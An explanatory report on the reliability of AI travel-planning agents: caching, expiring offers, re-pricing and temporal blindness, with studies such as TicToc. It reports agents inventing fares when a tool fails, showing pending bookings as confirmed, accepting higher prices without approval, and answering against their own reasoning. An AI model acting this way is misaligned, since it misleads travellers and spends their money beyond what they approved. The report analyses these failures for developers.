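# Reliability of AI travel-planning agents that use live flight, hotel and weather data

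## How a travel-planning agent works

A travel-planning agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls outside services, such as flight search, hotel search or weather forecasts, and uses the results to choose its next step, until it has a trip to show the traveller or to book. As of the end of 2026, both Google and Booking Holdings, the parent company of Booking.com, offer such agents. Their plans can be wrong even when every service responds without an error, mostly because of how the loop works.

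A travel-planning agent uses a language model. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026), a survey of how researchers apply these models to travel and movement, describes them as neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict text, usually one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training gives a model a good deal of general knowledge, such as that Lisbon has an airport and that Sintra is a hill town west of the city. But training stops on some date, so it doesn't cover next March's fares. If someone asks for one anyway, a model without tools may well produce a figure of a few hundred dollars, because that is a likely continuation of the text.

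The agent gets live data through tools, which are outside services it can call with stated parameters. The developer includes a short description of each tool in the model's input, giving its name, what it returns and which parameters it needs. When a search would help, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, instead of a sentence for the traveller. For a flight search, the request might contain the airport codes BOS and LIS, two dates and the number of adults. The model doesn't contact the airline itself. An ordinary program around the model recognises the format, sends the request to the service and adds the reply, known as the tool output, to the text that the model works from.

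The agent's working memory is its context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's instructions, the traveller's request, and the calls made so far with their outputs. All its information about today's flights is therefore text that the program placed there earlier. If a fare changes a minute later, the text stays the same, and only another call can bring in the new fare. Even that call may bring in an old fare, since some services return stored results from a cache, and the offers themselves expire.

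### The loop, step by step

Suppose a couple in Boston wants to fly to Lisbon on the evening of 10 March, stay four nights, spend no more than $2,000 on flights and hotel combined, and walk near Sintra for one day.

The agent starts by reading the request. Gao and Wu define itinerary planning as turning a request, often an underspecified one, into a feasible chronological sequence of activities and trips. They separate hard constraints, which a plan must meet exactly (budgets, opening hours, travel times, room availability), from soft preferences, such as a taste for museums or a tolerance for long walks. The couple's budget is a hard constraint. Their day near Sintra is harder to classify because, although they clearly want it, they have not said whether they mean a stroll between palaces or six hours on steep paths. The agent can ask them, but if it guesses instead, the guess goes into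 the context window and the agent treats it in every later step as something the couple requested.

Next the agent chooses a tool. In this example, it should search for flights first, because the arrival date determines which nights the couple need a room.

The agent then fills in the search parameters by converting what the couple wrote into values each service accepts. The flight search needs Boston, Lisbon, 10 March out, 15 March back, two adults and a currency. The flight leaves in the evening and lands on 11 March, so the hotel search needs check-in on 11 March and check-out on 15 March, although the only date in the couple's message is the 10th. The service cannot detect a wrong conversion. If the agent enters the 10th as the check-in date, the hotel search will return accurate prices for a stay that starts one night too early.

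Flight and hotel searches give the agent lists of offers. An offer is a particular flight or room at a particular price, which the traveller can buy until the offer expires. For example, the agent might pick return flights at $640 a person and a hotel room at $150 a night. Search results can omit important details. A flight search may return the carrier, times and price but have no field for checked bags.

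The agent then combines the results. Two tickets cost $1,280 and four nights cost $600, for a total of $1,880, which is $120 under budget. The agent schedules the walk for 13 March, perhaps after checking a weather service and a timetable. If the total had been $2,100, the agent would have gone back and searched for a cheaper hotel. The process is a loop because the agent can return to earlier steps in this way. One common way to organise the loop is ReAct prompting, which Gao and Wu include among the standard techniques. In ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, so each output can change the next step.

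According to Gao and Wu's survey, many developers add a separate module to verify or optimise the plan, because long itineraries are hard to keep consistent when many constraints must hold exactly and the facts can change. In one system the survey describes, by Ju and colleagues, the model only translates the request into structured data, and a mathematical solver computes the itinerary from it. This helps with sums and timetables, but the solver does not check its inputs, so it cannot correct a wrong date in the data or a fare that has gone up since the search.

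Finally, the agent presents the trip or books it. The plan may include a fare from a tool output, an opening hour the model learned in training and a walking time with no source. Because all three are written in the same style, a reader cannot tell them apart from the wording.

### Five ways the plan can be wrong

The couple's plan can fail in five ways, and each has its own definition.

- A plan is *stale* when it uses data that were correct when the service recorded them and are no longer correct: the fare was $640 in the morning, and by the evening the airline wants $710.
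- A plan is *mismatched* when each item of data is correct but the items do not fit each other or the request: a room from 10 to 14 March also costs $600, so the total still reads $1,880, but the couple pay for a night that they spend over the Atlantic and have no bed for their last one.
- A detail is *fabricated* when no tool output or other source supports it: the plan promises each traveller a free checked bag, and the flight search returned nothing about bags.
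- A recommendation is *unverifiable* when it lacks a source that the traveller can open, that says what the plan claims, and that is current and trustworthy: the plan praises a particular trail near Sintra and links to a page that does not mention it, though the trail may well exist and be lovely.
- Advice *goes beyond the evidence* when a source supports a weaker statement than the one in the plan: a forecast of a dry day in Lisbon turns into an assurance that the paths above Sintra will be safe.

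The couple would see only symptoms, and one symptom can have several causes. Suppose the plan lists a fare of $640 a person, but the airline's checkout page shows $710. Two tickets now cost $1,420, which raises the trip's total to $2,020, $20 over budget.

If the airline raises the fare after the search, the price the agent found is out of date. The remedy is re-pricing, which means asking the supplier again for the current price and availability of the chosen offer just before booking.

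The agent might instead have searched for one adult and doubled the fare, when the airline had only one seat left at $640 and charges $710 each for two people booking together. The call then doesn't match the request. Re-pricing would make things worse, because the supplier would correctly confirm that one adult can still fly for $640, and the plan would pass its check. Comparing the call's parameters with what the couple asked for catches the error.

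The $640 fare may also not have come from any tool. For example, the flight search may have timed out and the model filled in a plausible fare. The developer then has no offer to re-price and no call to compare with the request. Detecting this fault requires a provenance record, which stores the tool call that produced each fact in the plan and the time of that call. The agent should never show the traveller a price that has no entry in that record. Three different faults can therefore cause the same $70 difference, and a developer who treats every wrong price as an old price will fix only the first.

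### Agents that suggest and agents that book

How much harm such an error does depends largely on who makes the purchase. Some agents only suggest travel options. According to Google's product page *ai trip planner*, the company's Gemini assistant finds and compares flights and hotels through Google's own search services, then gives the user links to complete the booking elsewhere. The travel search site KAYAK, which belongs to Booking Holdings, has a related design in Ask AI, which shows the conversation beside the usual list of results and updates the list as the user types (KAYAK, 2026). The traveller can then see the offers themselves as well as the model's description of them.

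When an agent only suggests bookings, the user still sees a checkout page before paying. Most outdated fares can be caught there. A wrong check-in date is easier to miss, because the agent's link may carry the date over to the checkout page and a tired user may not check it. The page doesn't help users catch a footpath that the agent invented.

An agent that can book travel can remove the traveller's chance to check the details before paying. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) repeats an unnamed law firm's account of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller on the way to Naples, Italy. The story is second-hand and gives no date or product, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it does show how an ordinary mix-up can lose money once the agent can pay. The article also warns that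 assistants sometimes display a booking as confirmed while it is still pending, a mistake that is possible only when an agent handles bookings.

Google's AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine, suggests flights and has begun to book hotels. Byers (2026), in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, announced that it shows the latest flight prices from more than 300 airlines and travel sites, and that the user then buys the ticket from the airline or a booking platform. Hotel booking is available in the United States, in English, with ten partners that include Marriott, Hilton, Expedia and Booking.com. Within the chat, the user picks a room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay. The hotel or booking platform remains the seller and handles customer service. Byers gives no figure for how often a price in AI Mode still holds when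 the user goes to pay.

Lola, which launched at the end of September 2026, goes further by advertising every option it shows as "real, live, and bookable in that moment" and letting members book without leaving the conversation. If that is accurate, offers are current when they are displayed, but may not be when the traveller returns to them later. The company's page says Lola covers flights, whereas *Lola, i co-founder di Kayak lanciano un assistente AI* (Motta, 2026) mentions only hotels, restaurants, events and activities, so the Boston couple might have had to find their tickets elsewhere. Lola is backed by Booking.com's parent company and was founded by Steve Hafner and Paul English, who earlier co-founded KAYAK, though press coverage tends to treat it as a Booking.com product, as in the headline *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026).

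Booking Holdings has a second agent, Vayo, which opened in private beta on 14 October 2026 with a planned investment of $100 million, according to a release from Vayo (2026). A month later, Vayo (2026) announced that it could book every part of a trip. Vayo reads the traveller's mailbox for confirmations of flights and rooms already booked, assembles them into an itinerary and fills the gaps. *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Vayo books either through a direct connection to the supplier's system or by operating the supplier's website as a person would. Where a supplier refuses bookings by third parties, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to pay. Some of these refusals specifically target software, such as United Airlines' ban on booking agents.

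Use of these agents is still limited. Vayo is open only to invited users in the United States and is expected to open to everyone in the first half of 2027, according to 商傳媒's *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026). The same report puts AI tools' share of hotel room nights at under 1% as of August 2026, but it gives no source for the figure, which predates both Lola and Vayo.

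## Prices and availability that are old when they arrive

A flight search can return a fare that is already out of date, even when the service is working as designed. Several companies sit between the airline and the agent and store the results of earlier searches, so a "live" travel tool is often retrieving one of those stored results.

### From the airline to the agent

The $640 fare from Boston to Lisbon starts in the airline's pricing system. An aggregator collects fares from many airlines and supplies them to sellers. The industry calls the largest aggregators, such as Sabre, Amadeus and Travelport, global distribution systems. An online travel agency sells the ticket to the public. A metasearch engine, or price-comparison site, such as Skyscanner gathers prices from many agencies and airlines and sends the traveller to one of them to pay. A developer can connect an agent's flight tool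 to any of these companies.

Each company may run a cache, a store of earlier answers that it reuses instead of asking its own supplier. According to Semyvolos's *Caching Strategies in OTAs*, when a search comes in, an online travel agency first looks for a stored answer younger than a set time limit. If it has one, it can show prices within milliseconds. Otherwise it asks the supplier, shows the reply and stores a copy for the next search. Some agencies also delete a stored answer early, for instance after selling the room themselves or when a hotel's system notifies them of a change, but many suppliers still send only periodic updates.

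Some agencies return an expired price while they fetch a new one in the background, so the first person to search gets the old price and the next person gets the new one. Semyvolos considers this risky for air fares, and gives the example of a $400 flight that costs $450 by the time the traveller clicks on it. An AI agent that searches only once may get the old price.

Skyscanner's *Caching Overview*, a help page for the companies that supply its prices, lists how long Skyscanner reuses a price. On the results page, the default limit is one hour for flights leaving this week, four hours for flights leaving later this month and eight hours for flights after that. If a search found no flights, Skyscanner reuses that empty answer for 36 hours. Once the traveller opens the booking panel for a flight, the limit drops to 10 minutes, and Skyscanner asks every supplier again if the traveller stays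 there longer. Suppliers can ask for different limits on the results page but not in the booking panel.

Skyscanner has since introduced dynamic caching, so these defaults are now only a rough guide to the age of a price on the results page. A machine-learning model uses historical data to set an initial limit on the age of cached prices, and the system adjusts that limit every hour by comparing a sample of cached prices with the suppliers' current ones. According to Skyscanner, the limit for the booking panel stays at 10 minutes, and the new system does not yet affect empty answers.

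An outdated search result that shows no availability can do more damage than an outdated price. Suppose an airline releases seats to Lisbon an hour after a search found none. An agent that searches the next morning may still get the old empty result, and it will then move the trip to other dates or another airport. Re-pricing can't correct this mistake because the agent has no offer to re-price.

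Skyscanner's limits also cover only its own cache. Airlines, aggregators, agencies and comparison sites all run caches without coordinating them, so one company can store a price that another had already stored for hours. Burke's *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture* describes this as "cache to cache to cache", a phrase from *Look-to-Book* (2025), a white paper about search traffic. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, worked on the white paper with 14 airlines, 11 technology providers and eight sellers.

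When a fare passes through several caches, the time it spends in each adds to its age. For example, an aggregator might keep fares for two hours, an agency for four and a comparison site for eight. The agency may copy a fare that is two hours old, and the comparison site may copy it when it is six hours old. The agent can then receive a 14-hour-old fare even though every company has kept to its own limit. If each company records only when it received the fare, the comparison site's time stamp will make the fare look eight hours old at most. An agent that reuses its own earlier search results adds another cache.

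### How often an old price still holds

The effect of old prices on a plan depends on how often fares change. If, for illustration, a fare changes at random moments, on average once every 24 hours, the probability that it has not changed after *t* hours is e^(−t/24). That is about 72% after eight hours and about 56% after the 14 hours in the example above.

Most cached prices are younger than the limit, however. If searches arrive evenly over the life of a stored price, the average price shown under the eight-hour rule still holds with a probability of about 85%. Applied to Skyscanner's default limits, the same assumptions give these figures:

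| Where the price appears | Time limit | Chance that a price at the limit still holds | Average over all prices shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking panel | 10 minutes | 99% | over 99% |
| Results page, flight leaves this week | 1 hour | 96% | 98% |
| Results page, flight leaves this month | 4 hours | 85% | 92% |
| Results page, flight leaves later | 8 hours | 72% | 85% |

The table probably overstates how well the one-hour rule works, since fares tend to change faster close to departure. If fares in the week before departure changed every three hours on average, a one-hour-old price would have a 72% chance of still being correct, the same as the eight-hour-old price in the last row.

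Agents that look for the cheapest fare also tend to pick outdated prices that are too low. Suppose a flight now costs $710, and nine sites show that price while a tenth still shows this morning's $640. The agent will choose the tenth site. An outdated price that is too high makes a flight look expensive, so the agent passes over it. The fare in the plan is therefore less likely to hold than an average fare from the same search.

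A trip also depends on several prices holding at once. If each quote has a 0.95 probability of holding and the quotes are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95³, or about 0.86, for three quotes, such as two separate flight tickets and a hotel room, and about 0.60 for ten. In practice, prices often rise together, for example when a holiday fills both planes and hotels. When they do, the probability that all three quotes hold is between 0.86 and 0.95.

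A price rise ruins the plan if it exceeds the money left in the budget. The Boston couple can pay up to $60 more per seat and stay within budget.

### How long an offer lasts

Even a fresh price is available only for a limited time. Duffel, a company that lets other companies' software search for and book flights, gives every offer an expiry time, typically within 30 minutes, according to the *Offers* page of its technical documentation. After that, nobody can book the offer. If travellers discuss the plan over a long lunch, the agent has to search again when they return, even if the fare hasn't changed. Some airlines let buyers hold seats and pay later, which gives them more time to decide.

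Duffel warns that an offer's price can change before the offer expires, and that the list of offers from a search is neither complete nor fully up to date. It tells developers to request the chosen offer again on its own, which returns the latest price and sometimes details missing from the list, such as the baggage allowance. Even then, Duffel doesn't promise that the offer will be available at booking.

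To re-price a flight, the agent requests the chosen offer again just before booking, as Duffel's *Test your integration* recommends. The program around the model should compare the new total with the one the traveller approved, and ask the traveller to approve again if the new total is higher. Then the agent sends the booking request with the new total.

The airline can still refuse the booking. If the offer is gone, Duffel returns a "no longer available" error and the agent has to start a new search. If only the price has changed, Duffel may return a "price changed" error, and the agent can fetch the offer again and retry with the new total. Duffel used to return the "no longer available" error in both cases, so a small price change could force the agent to start a new search.

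The retry can fail too. Duffel's *A new order creation error code* warns that an airline's pricing and booking systems are sometimes out of sync. The booking system rejects the old price, but the pricing system keeps returning it. An agent that follows the usual advice will fetch the same wrong price, try to book it and fail again, so the developer should limit the number of retries. Developers can test some of these situations in Duffel's test environment, where a flight from Heathrow to Stansted changes price after the search and one from Gatwick to Heathrow becomes unavailable.

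### Hotel rates

Hotel suppliers work in a similar way. Booking.com's *Pricing troubleshooting*, written for companies that sell its rooms through their own sites or apps, describes a preview step just before booking. The preview returns the final price and a token, a code that the seller must include in the booking request. The token expires after 15 minutes, and Booking.com doesn't guarantee the room or the price even within that time. If the price changes, the booking request fails with an error that gives the new price, and the seller has to request another preview.

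A sold-out room may also keep appearing in Booking.com's availability results until the cache updates. Booking.com advises sellers to filter out such rooms themselves. An agent that doesn't do this could search again after a failed booking and choose the same room.

Expedia Group's *Shopping* describes three possible results of the company's equivalent check. If the price matches, the seller receives a link to book the room. If the price has changed, the seller receives the new price and a link to book at that price. If the rate is no longer available, the seller receives a link to search again. These links also expire after a short time. Developers have to handle price changes carefully, because an agent that simply follows the booking link will accept the new price on the traveller's behalf, even if it is higher.

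Other suppliers' rules differ, which matters to a developer who connects an agent to more than one of them. HBX Group's *Hotel Booking API* requires the extra check only for rates labelled "recheck". Emerging Travel Group's *Prebook rate from search step* recommends checking within 38 minutes of the search and warns that skipping the check raises the risk of a "sold out" error at booking. Agoda accepts a price that differs from the expected one by less than a set percentage, so a price that passes its check may still not be exactly the one expected.

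The couple's trip combines a flight offer that might last 30 minutes with a room price that might last 15. If the agent buys the tickets first and the room then sells out, the couple have flights to Lisbon but no room at the planned price. Checking both before paying for either reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the room can still sell out while the agent is paying for the flights.

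An agent also can't avoid old prices by running the final check on every room it considers. The hotel supplier Bonotel offers a check that bypasses the cache and returns the current rate, but Bonotel's *Pre-Book* tells customers to use this check only right before a reservation. A customer that normally makes 20 reservations a day should make about 20 checks, and Bonotel slows down customers that make too many.

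### Why more searching can make prices older

Suppliers limit these requests because each one uses computing power and most never lead to a sale. The industry tracks the problem with the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches for each ticket sold. IATA's magazine *Airlines* (2025) puts the ratio at tens of thousands to one and reports that large price-comparison sites can reach 100 billion requests a day. It concludes that, with that much traffic, companies can respond in near real time only by caching.

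Burke, an executive at the flight-data company OAG, estimates that airlines handled 100 to 200 searches per ticket around 2005 and about 10,000 to 20,000 in mid-2026. In PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad*, Sebastien Gibergues, a former vice president at Amadeus, explains part of the growth. He assumes that a person makes about 20 searches before buying a ticket and that a price-comparison site turns each one into about 100 requests to airlines and agencies, for a total of about 2,000. Burke says newer features, such as calendars that show the cheapest fare for each day, multiply the number by at least ten. A one-month calendar can take about 450 requests.

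Burke projects up to 200,000 searches per ticket as agents do more of the searching, but he warns readers not to take his numbers literally. OAG's *Direct Shopping Data built with airlines, governed by airlines* gives different figures, with a maximum of 3,000 searches per ticket for the 2010s and 300,000 for the 2020s. All these figures are rough, and the growth in searches per ticket is much better supported than any particular number.

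Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* reports that Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance technology company, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search Etihad Airways' website for a single ticket. The agent retrieved 881,076 fare options covering four routes, a month of dates and every possible stopover. No person would have looked through even a small part of them. One search can return many fares, so this figure is not the number of searches.

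Searches like this can cost more than a sale brings in. Skift describes a theoretical model in which an agent's searches cost $35 to $65 per booking while the seller earns a commission of $25 to $30. The model is not evidence that sellers already lose money this way. But Semyvolos explains that airlines can also charge more to sellers that search too much and book too little, or slow down their requests. A travel site therefore has good reason to cut its searches, whatever their exact cost.

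Travel sites can easily reduce their requests to airlines by caching prices for longer. On a busy route, raising the time limit from four hours to eight cuts a site's requests to the airline from six a day to three. If fares change once a day on average, it also lowers the share of displayed prices that are still accurate from 92% to 85%. An agent that searches more may find its user a better fare, but the combined searches of many agents give travel sites a reason to show everyone older prices.

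### Smarter caches and approximate prices

The travel industry mainly responds to this problem by choosing more carefully when to use a cached price and by showing approximate prices until the traveller is close to booking.

In February 2026, the aggregator Sabre launched a system that uses a predictive algorithm to decide, for each search, whether to return a stored fare or ask the airline for a current one. Sabre (2026) reports that stored fares agreed with live ones up to 95% of the time and that customers' look-to-book ratios (searches per booking) fell by up to 28%. The press release's headline omits "up to" from the 95% figure. These are Sabre's figures for its own product, and it doesn't explain what counts as agreement.

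Even if 95% were typical, about one fare in 20 would be wrong, and a trip with three such fares would have all of them correct only about 86% of the time. An average can also hide large differences. Suppose nine-tenths of searches were for stable fares, and 99% of those fares were correct. An overall figure of 95% would then mean that only 59% of the remaining, fast-changing fares were correct, and these are the fares for which travellers most need a current price.

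Caching works best when an airline sets its fares in advance and offers everyone the same ones. It works less well when airlines adjust prices continuously, bundle seats and bags with the ticket, or personalise offers, because a price tailored to one traveller can't be reused for the next. Madhavan Kasthuri, a Sabre executive, acknowledged this limit to PhocusWire. Burke adds that Sabre's system probably doesn't cover the fares on airlines' own websites, where such pricing is most common. He works for a company that promotes the other approach, but his point is consistent with Kasthuri's.

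OAG proposes showing indicative prices first. A bookable price is one the traveller can pay now, while an indicative price is an estimate or a range. It is enough to tell a $1,000 trip from a $3,000 one, or to see whether July is cheaper than June. A site can calculate it from fares that are hours old and show the same range to thousands of people. The airline then calculates an exact offer only when someone seems ready to buy.

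Burke accepts that this won't reduce the number of searches, but it could greatly reduce the work needed to answer most of them. If agents made 200,000 searches per ticket and indicative prices answered 99% of them, the airline would calculate 2,000 full offers, a tenth of the work of answering 20,000 searches with full offers. OAG sells data on flight searches and prices, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that only 1% of an agent's searches need an exact price.

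Agents with a fixed budget may need exact prices more often than that. Suppose the Boston couple's agent receives an indicative fare of $600 to $750 per person. With the $600 hotel, the trip would cost between $1,800 and $2,100. The couple can see that Lisbon is roughly within their budget, but the agent can't tell them whether the trip will cost less than $2,000 until it has a bookable fare.

The agent must also distinguish estimated prices from bookable ones when it writes the plan. Booking.com tells sellers to label prices from early searches as "estimated" or "starting from". An agent that copies the number without the label turns a reasonable estimate into a wrong price. Travel websites can separate the two kinds of price by page. A product manager whom Semyvolos quotes accepts inaccurate prices on a landing page, but not on a page with a "book" button. In a conversation with an agent,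 browsing and booking happen in the same place, so the traveller can tell an estimate from an offer only by the agent's wording.

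## Agents that rely on results they fetched earlier

At noon, the Boston couple's agent finds tickets to Lisbon at $640 each. When the couple write "book it" at two o'clock, the fare has risen to $710. The agent could get the new fare by calling the flight tool again, but the noon result is still in its context window, so it confirms a total of $1,880 and goes on to payment.

This failure is temporal blindness, meaning that the agent doesn't account for the time that has passed since it fetched its data. It is easy to confuse with the caching problem because the couple see the same wrong price in both cases. In the caching problem, the agent requests the price again and the service returns an old one, whereas a temporally blind agent makes no new request even though a current price is available. A developer can tell the two apart from the log of tool calls. If the log shows a two o'clock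 call that returned $640, the developer should check the supplier's caches. If the last call was at noon, switching to a better supplier wouldn't help.

Short tests can easily miss the problem, because fares are less likely to change during a short test than during the day that travellers often spend thinking a trip over. If fares change once a day on average, as in the cache examples above, a fare fetched at noon has a 92% chance of still being correct at two o'clock, a 61% chance at midnight and a 37% chance at noon the next day.

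If the agent tries to book an expired offer, the supplier may catch the error by refusing it. This check doesn't cover information the agent only passes on to the traveller, such as whether a trail is open or a hotel still has rooms.

### The TicToc study

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) measured the problem with a dataset called TicToc, which has 76 scenarios in three classes of time sensitivity. In 29 scenarios, the information changes slowly, like an airline's baggage policy. In 25, it changes from time to time, like hotel rates or trail conditions. In 22, it can change within minutes or seconds, like train delays.

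Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool output could answer, provided the output is still correct. The user might ask whether a flight booking still stands, or repeat a request that failed earlier. Failed requests are a particular risk for travel-planning agents, because an agent that found no room on Monday may say no again on Wednesday without searching. GPT-4o generated the conversations from handwritten examples, and 1,864 remained after an automatic filter and a human inspection.

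The researchers then made three versions of each conversation that differed only in how much time passed before the last question. For hotel rates and other medium-sensitivity scenarios, the gap averaged three minutes, three hours or three days. The gaps were shorter for fast-changing information and reached months for slow-changing information. For each of the 5,592 samples, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 samples with a clear verdict. People wanted a tool call in 1,112 of them and a direct answer in 1,904.

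The study's main score, the normalized alignment rate, gives these two groups equal weight:

NAR = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of samples where people wanted a tool call and the model made one, and FN is the number where they wanted a call but the model didn't make one. TN is the number where people wanted a direct answer and got it, and FP is the number where they wanted a direct answer but the model called the tool. A model that always calls the tool, or never does, scores 0.50.

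The score alone doesn't show how often an agent will quote an old fare. If an agent calls the tool on 90% of the samples that need it and on 70% of those that don't, it avoids 30% of the unnecessary calls and scores (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60. An agent that calls the tool on 30% of the samples that need it and on 10% of the others also scores 0.60. A traveller would much prefer the first agent, which makes many unnecessary searches but misses only 10% of the necessary checks, while the second misses 70%.

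Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, most scored close to 0.50 and the best scored just above 0.55. With a timestamp on every message, some larger models improved, but none scored above 0.65. Most models also made more tool calls in both groups when they had timestamps, including the group where people wanted a direct answer.

Models also made more tool calls in longer conversations, even when the researchers compared samples with similar time gaps. They may be using the number of messages as a rough sign of how old the earlier results are. If so, a couple who chat with the agent for ten minutes are more likely to get a fresh search than a couple who send one message and come back three days later.

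In tests on Qwen3 models, whose written reasoning could be read, letting the models reason before answering helped little or not at all because their reasoning seldom considered elapsed time. Timestamps appeared in at most about 3% of the reasoning texts, and any words about time in 9% to 16%. When the reasoning did conclude that a tool call was necessary, the model almost always made the call.

A short reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses worked much better, greatly improving all five open models the researchers trained, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The test scenarios, which included hotel availability and trail conditions, were not in the training data, so the models had not memorised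 them.

TicToc measures agreement with people's judgement, not whether the data had changed. Leaving out the unclear samples removes 46% of the total, and a case involving a fare found two hours ago could easily be one of them. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so they are now old.

### Would a clock solve the problem?

Giving the agent a clock will lead it to re-check stored information only if it reads the clock, works out what the time means for that information, and acts on its conclusion. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately on five newer models.

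In one set of tests, a user has an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, and the conversation contains notes on how to prepare. The user returns 30 or 120 days after the appointment and asks how to plan the evening. The agent fails if it still recommends fasting for the check-up. The conversations are synthetic and in Chinese, and the tests concern advice rather than repeated tool calls, but the underlying problem is the same as when an agent relies on fetched results that have become outdated.

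When the user's message gave no date, four of the five models called the clock tool in 157 of a combined 168 responses. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, called it in 1 of its 42.

Su and colleagues examined 346 responses from after the appointment by the four models that showed their reasoning. In 342 of them, the models correctly wrote in their reasoning that the date had passed. Yet 120 of the 346 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. In 116 of those 120, the model had already written that the date was past, so giving these models a clock would not be enough to prevent the error.

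DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted its own reasoning in this way in 58 of 87 responses, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 53 of 88, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in none of 84. A developer can't tell whether an agent has the problem without testing the particular model.

The form of the time information made a large difference. Su and colleagues compared responses in which the agent had to call the clock itself with matched responses in which it received more help:

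| Help the agent received | Matched pairs | Errors without the help | Errors with the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Clock reading already in the conversation | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Note stating both dates and that the appointment had passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

In TicToc, Cheng and colleagues also tried stating the elapsed time, for example "2 minutes passed", but the score rose by at most 4 percentage points. This result may differ from the last row because "the appointment has passed" gives the model a conclusion, while "two hours passed" leaves it to judge whether a two-hour-old fare is still valid. This suggests that a travel agent needs a note such as "this offer expired at 12:30, so search again", although neither study tested one on flight offers.

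Models can make a new error even when a note correctly tells them that the appointment has passed. In 102 of 189 responses, they used wording associated with having attended it, though nothing in the record showed whether the user had gone. That count includes hedged phrases, so it overstates the number of false claims. A travel-planning agent could similarly treat the end of a hold on a seat as proof that someone bought the ticket.

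A clock reading also goes out of date. As *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains, a model can receive timestamps but has no access to the time it spends generating its own output. If the agent reads the clock at two o'clock and then compares hotels for 20 minutes, the latest time in its context is still two o'clock. By then, a room price that was valid for 15 minutes has expired.

Stronger models have trouble with time-dependent tasks too. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents in a simulated home that kept changing while they worked. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the time-related criteria on 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with each of the two models tested, Astra and Sol. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the agents, and the tasks test when agents act more than whether they decide to search again.

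### Leaving the comparison to ordinary software

If the model may not check how old a stored result is, the program around it can do so instead. The program lets the agent reuse the result for a set period after fetching it. Once that period ends, the agent must make a new call to use the data again.

In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small language model could learn rules of this kind from a separate time input. They fed the elapsed time into the model's internal layers as a number instead of writing it in the text. The model had to choose among four actions, including reusing stored data, refreshing it and waiting for a job to finish.

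The trained model chose correctly 93% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers set the elapsed time to zero, and to 33% when they substituted the time from another example. With a substituted time, the model usually chose the action that would have been correct for that time. The separate time input therefore works, and text from a web page can't overwrite it, but an inaccurate clock can make the agent choose the wrong action.

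Training the same model on written timestamps worked better still, with 99% accuracy, and a simple rule got every case right. Without training, the model scored about 37% with or without a written timestamp. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, and checking a flight offer with a stated expiry time is one of these.

*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks in which a tool returns a value that expires and that the agent must pass on unchanged, similar to the code a seller needs to book a room through Booking.com. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 77.8% of its runs. That score covers both expiry and exact copying, so it doesn't show how often expiry alone caused a failure.

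The researchers also let GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs. It succeeded in six without a hint and in eight when they told it what kind of error it had made. The hints didn't help with the time-related failures. Wang and colleagues point out that telling an agent it waited too long doesn't tell it what to do next. They suggest giving agents machine-readable time limits.

A program can also replace old results in the agent's context. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) changed files immediately after an agent had read them, then graded its answer against the new contents. They compared set-ups on 40 tasks, including one with no help, one with a warning that a file had changed, and one with a program called Concord. Concord either corrected the old text in the context or removed it and required the agent to read the file again.

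| Model | Correct without help | Correct with a warning | Correct with Concord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The GLM 5.2 runs show that warnings did not always work because the model sometimes saw them without reading the file again. It was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread a file after a warning, but in only two of eight when it saw the warning and read nothing more.

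Concord could observe every edit to the files, but a travel agent usually gets no notice when a fare changes. It has to judge from the fare's age whether it is still current, or fetch it again. Concord also doesn't update summaries and plans that the agent has already written. In the couple's case, a program like Concord could correct the fare to $710 in the tool output while the plan below it still gave a total of $1,880, so the agent would have to recalculate everything that depends on the fare.

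Different kinds of data need different time limits. *ChurnBench* (2026) compared two stores of data, one that software never refreshed and one that it refreshed on a schedule, with shorter intervals for faster-changing items. After one day, each store led to seven errors from outdated data in 180 tasks. After 28 days, the refreshed store led to four, and the other to eleven times as many. The errors depended on when the software had last refreshed each item, not when it had first built the store. A travel agent might therefore keep a baggage policy for weeks, a forecast for a few hours, and a flight offer only until it expires.

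### Outdated memories about the traveller

An agent that remembers its users can also rely on outdated information about them. Flight and hotel searches won't correct that information, though the user may have mentioned the change in passing.

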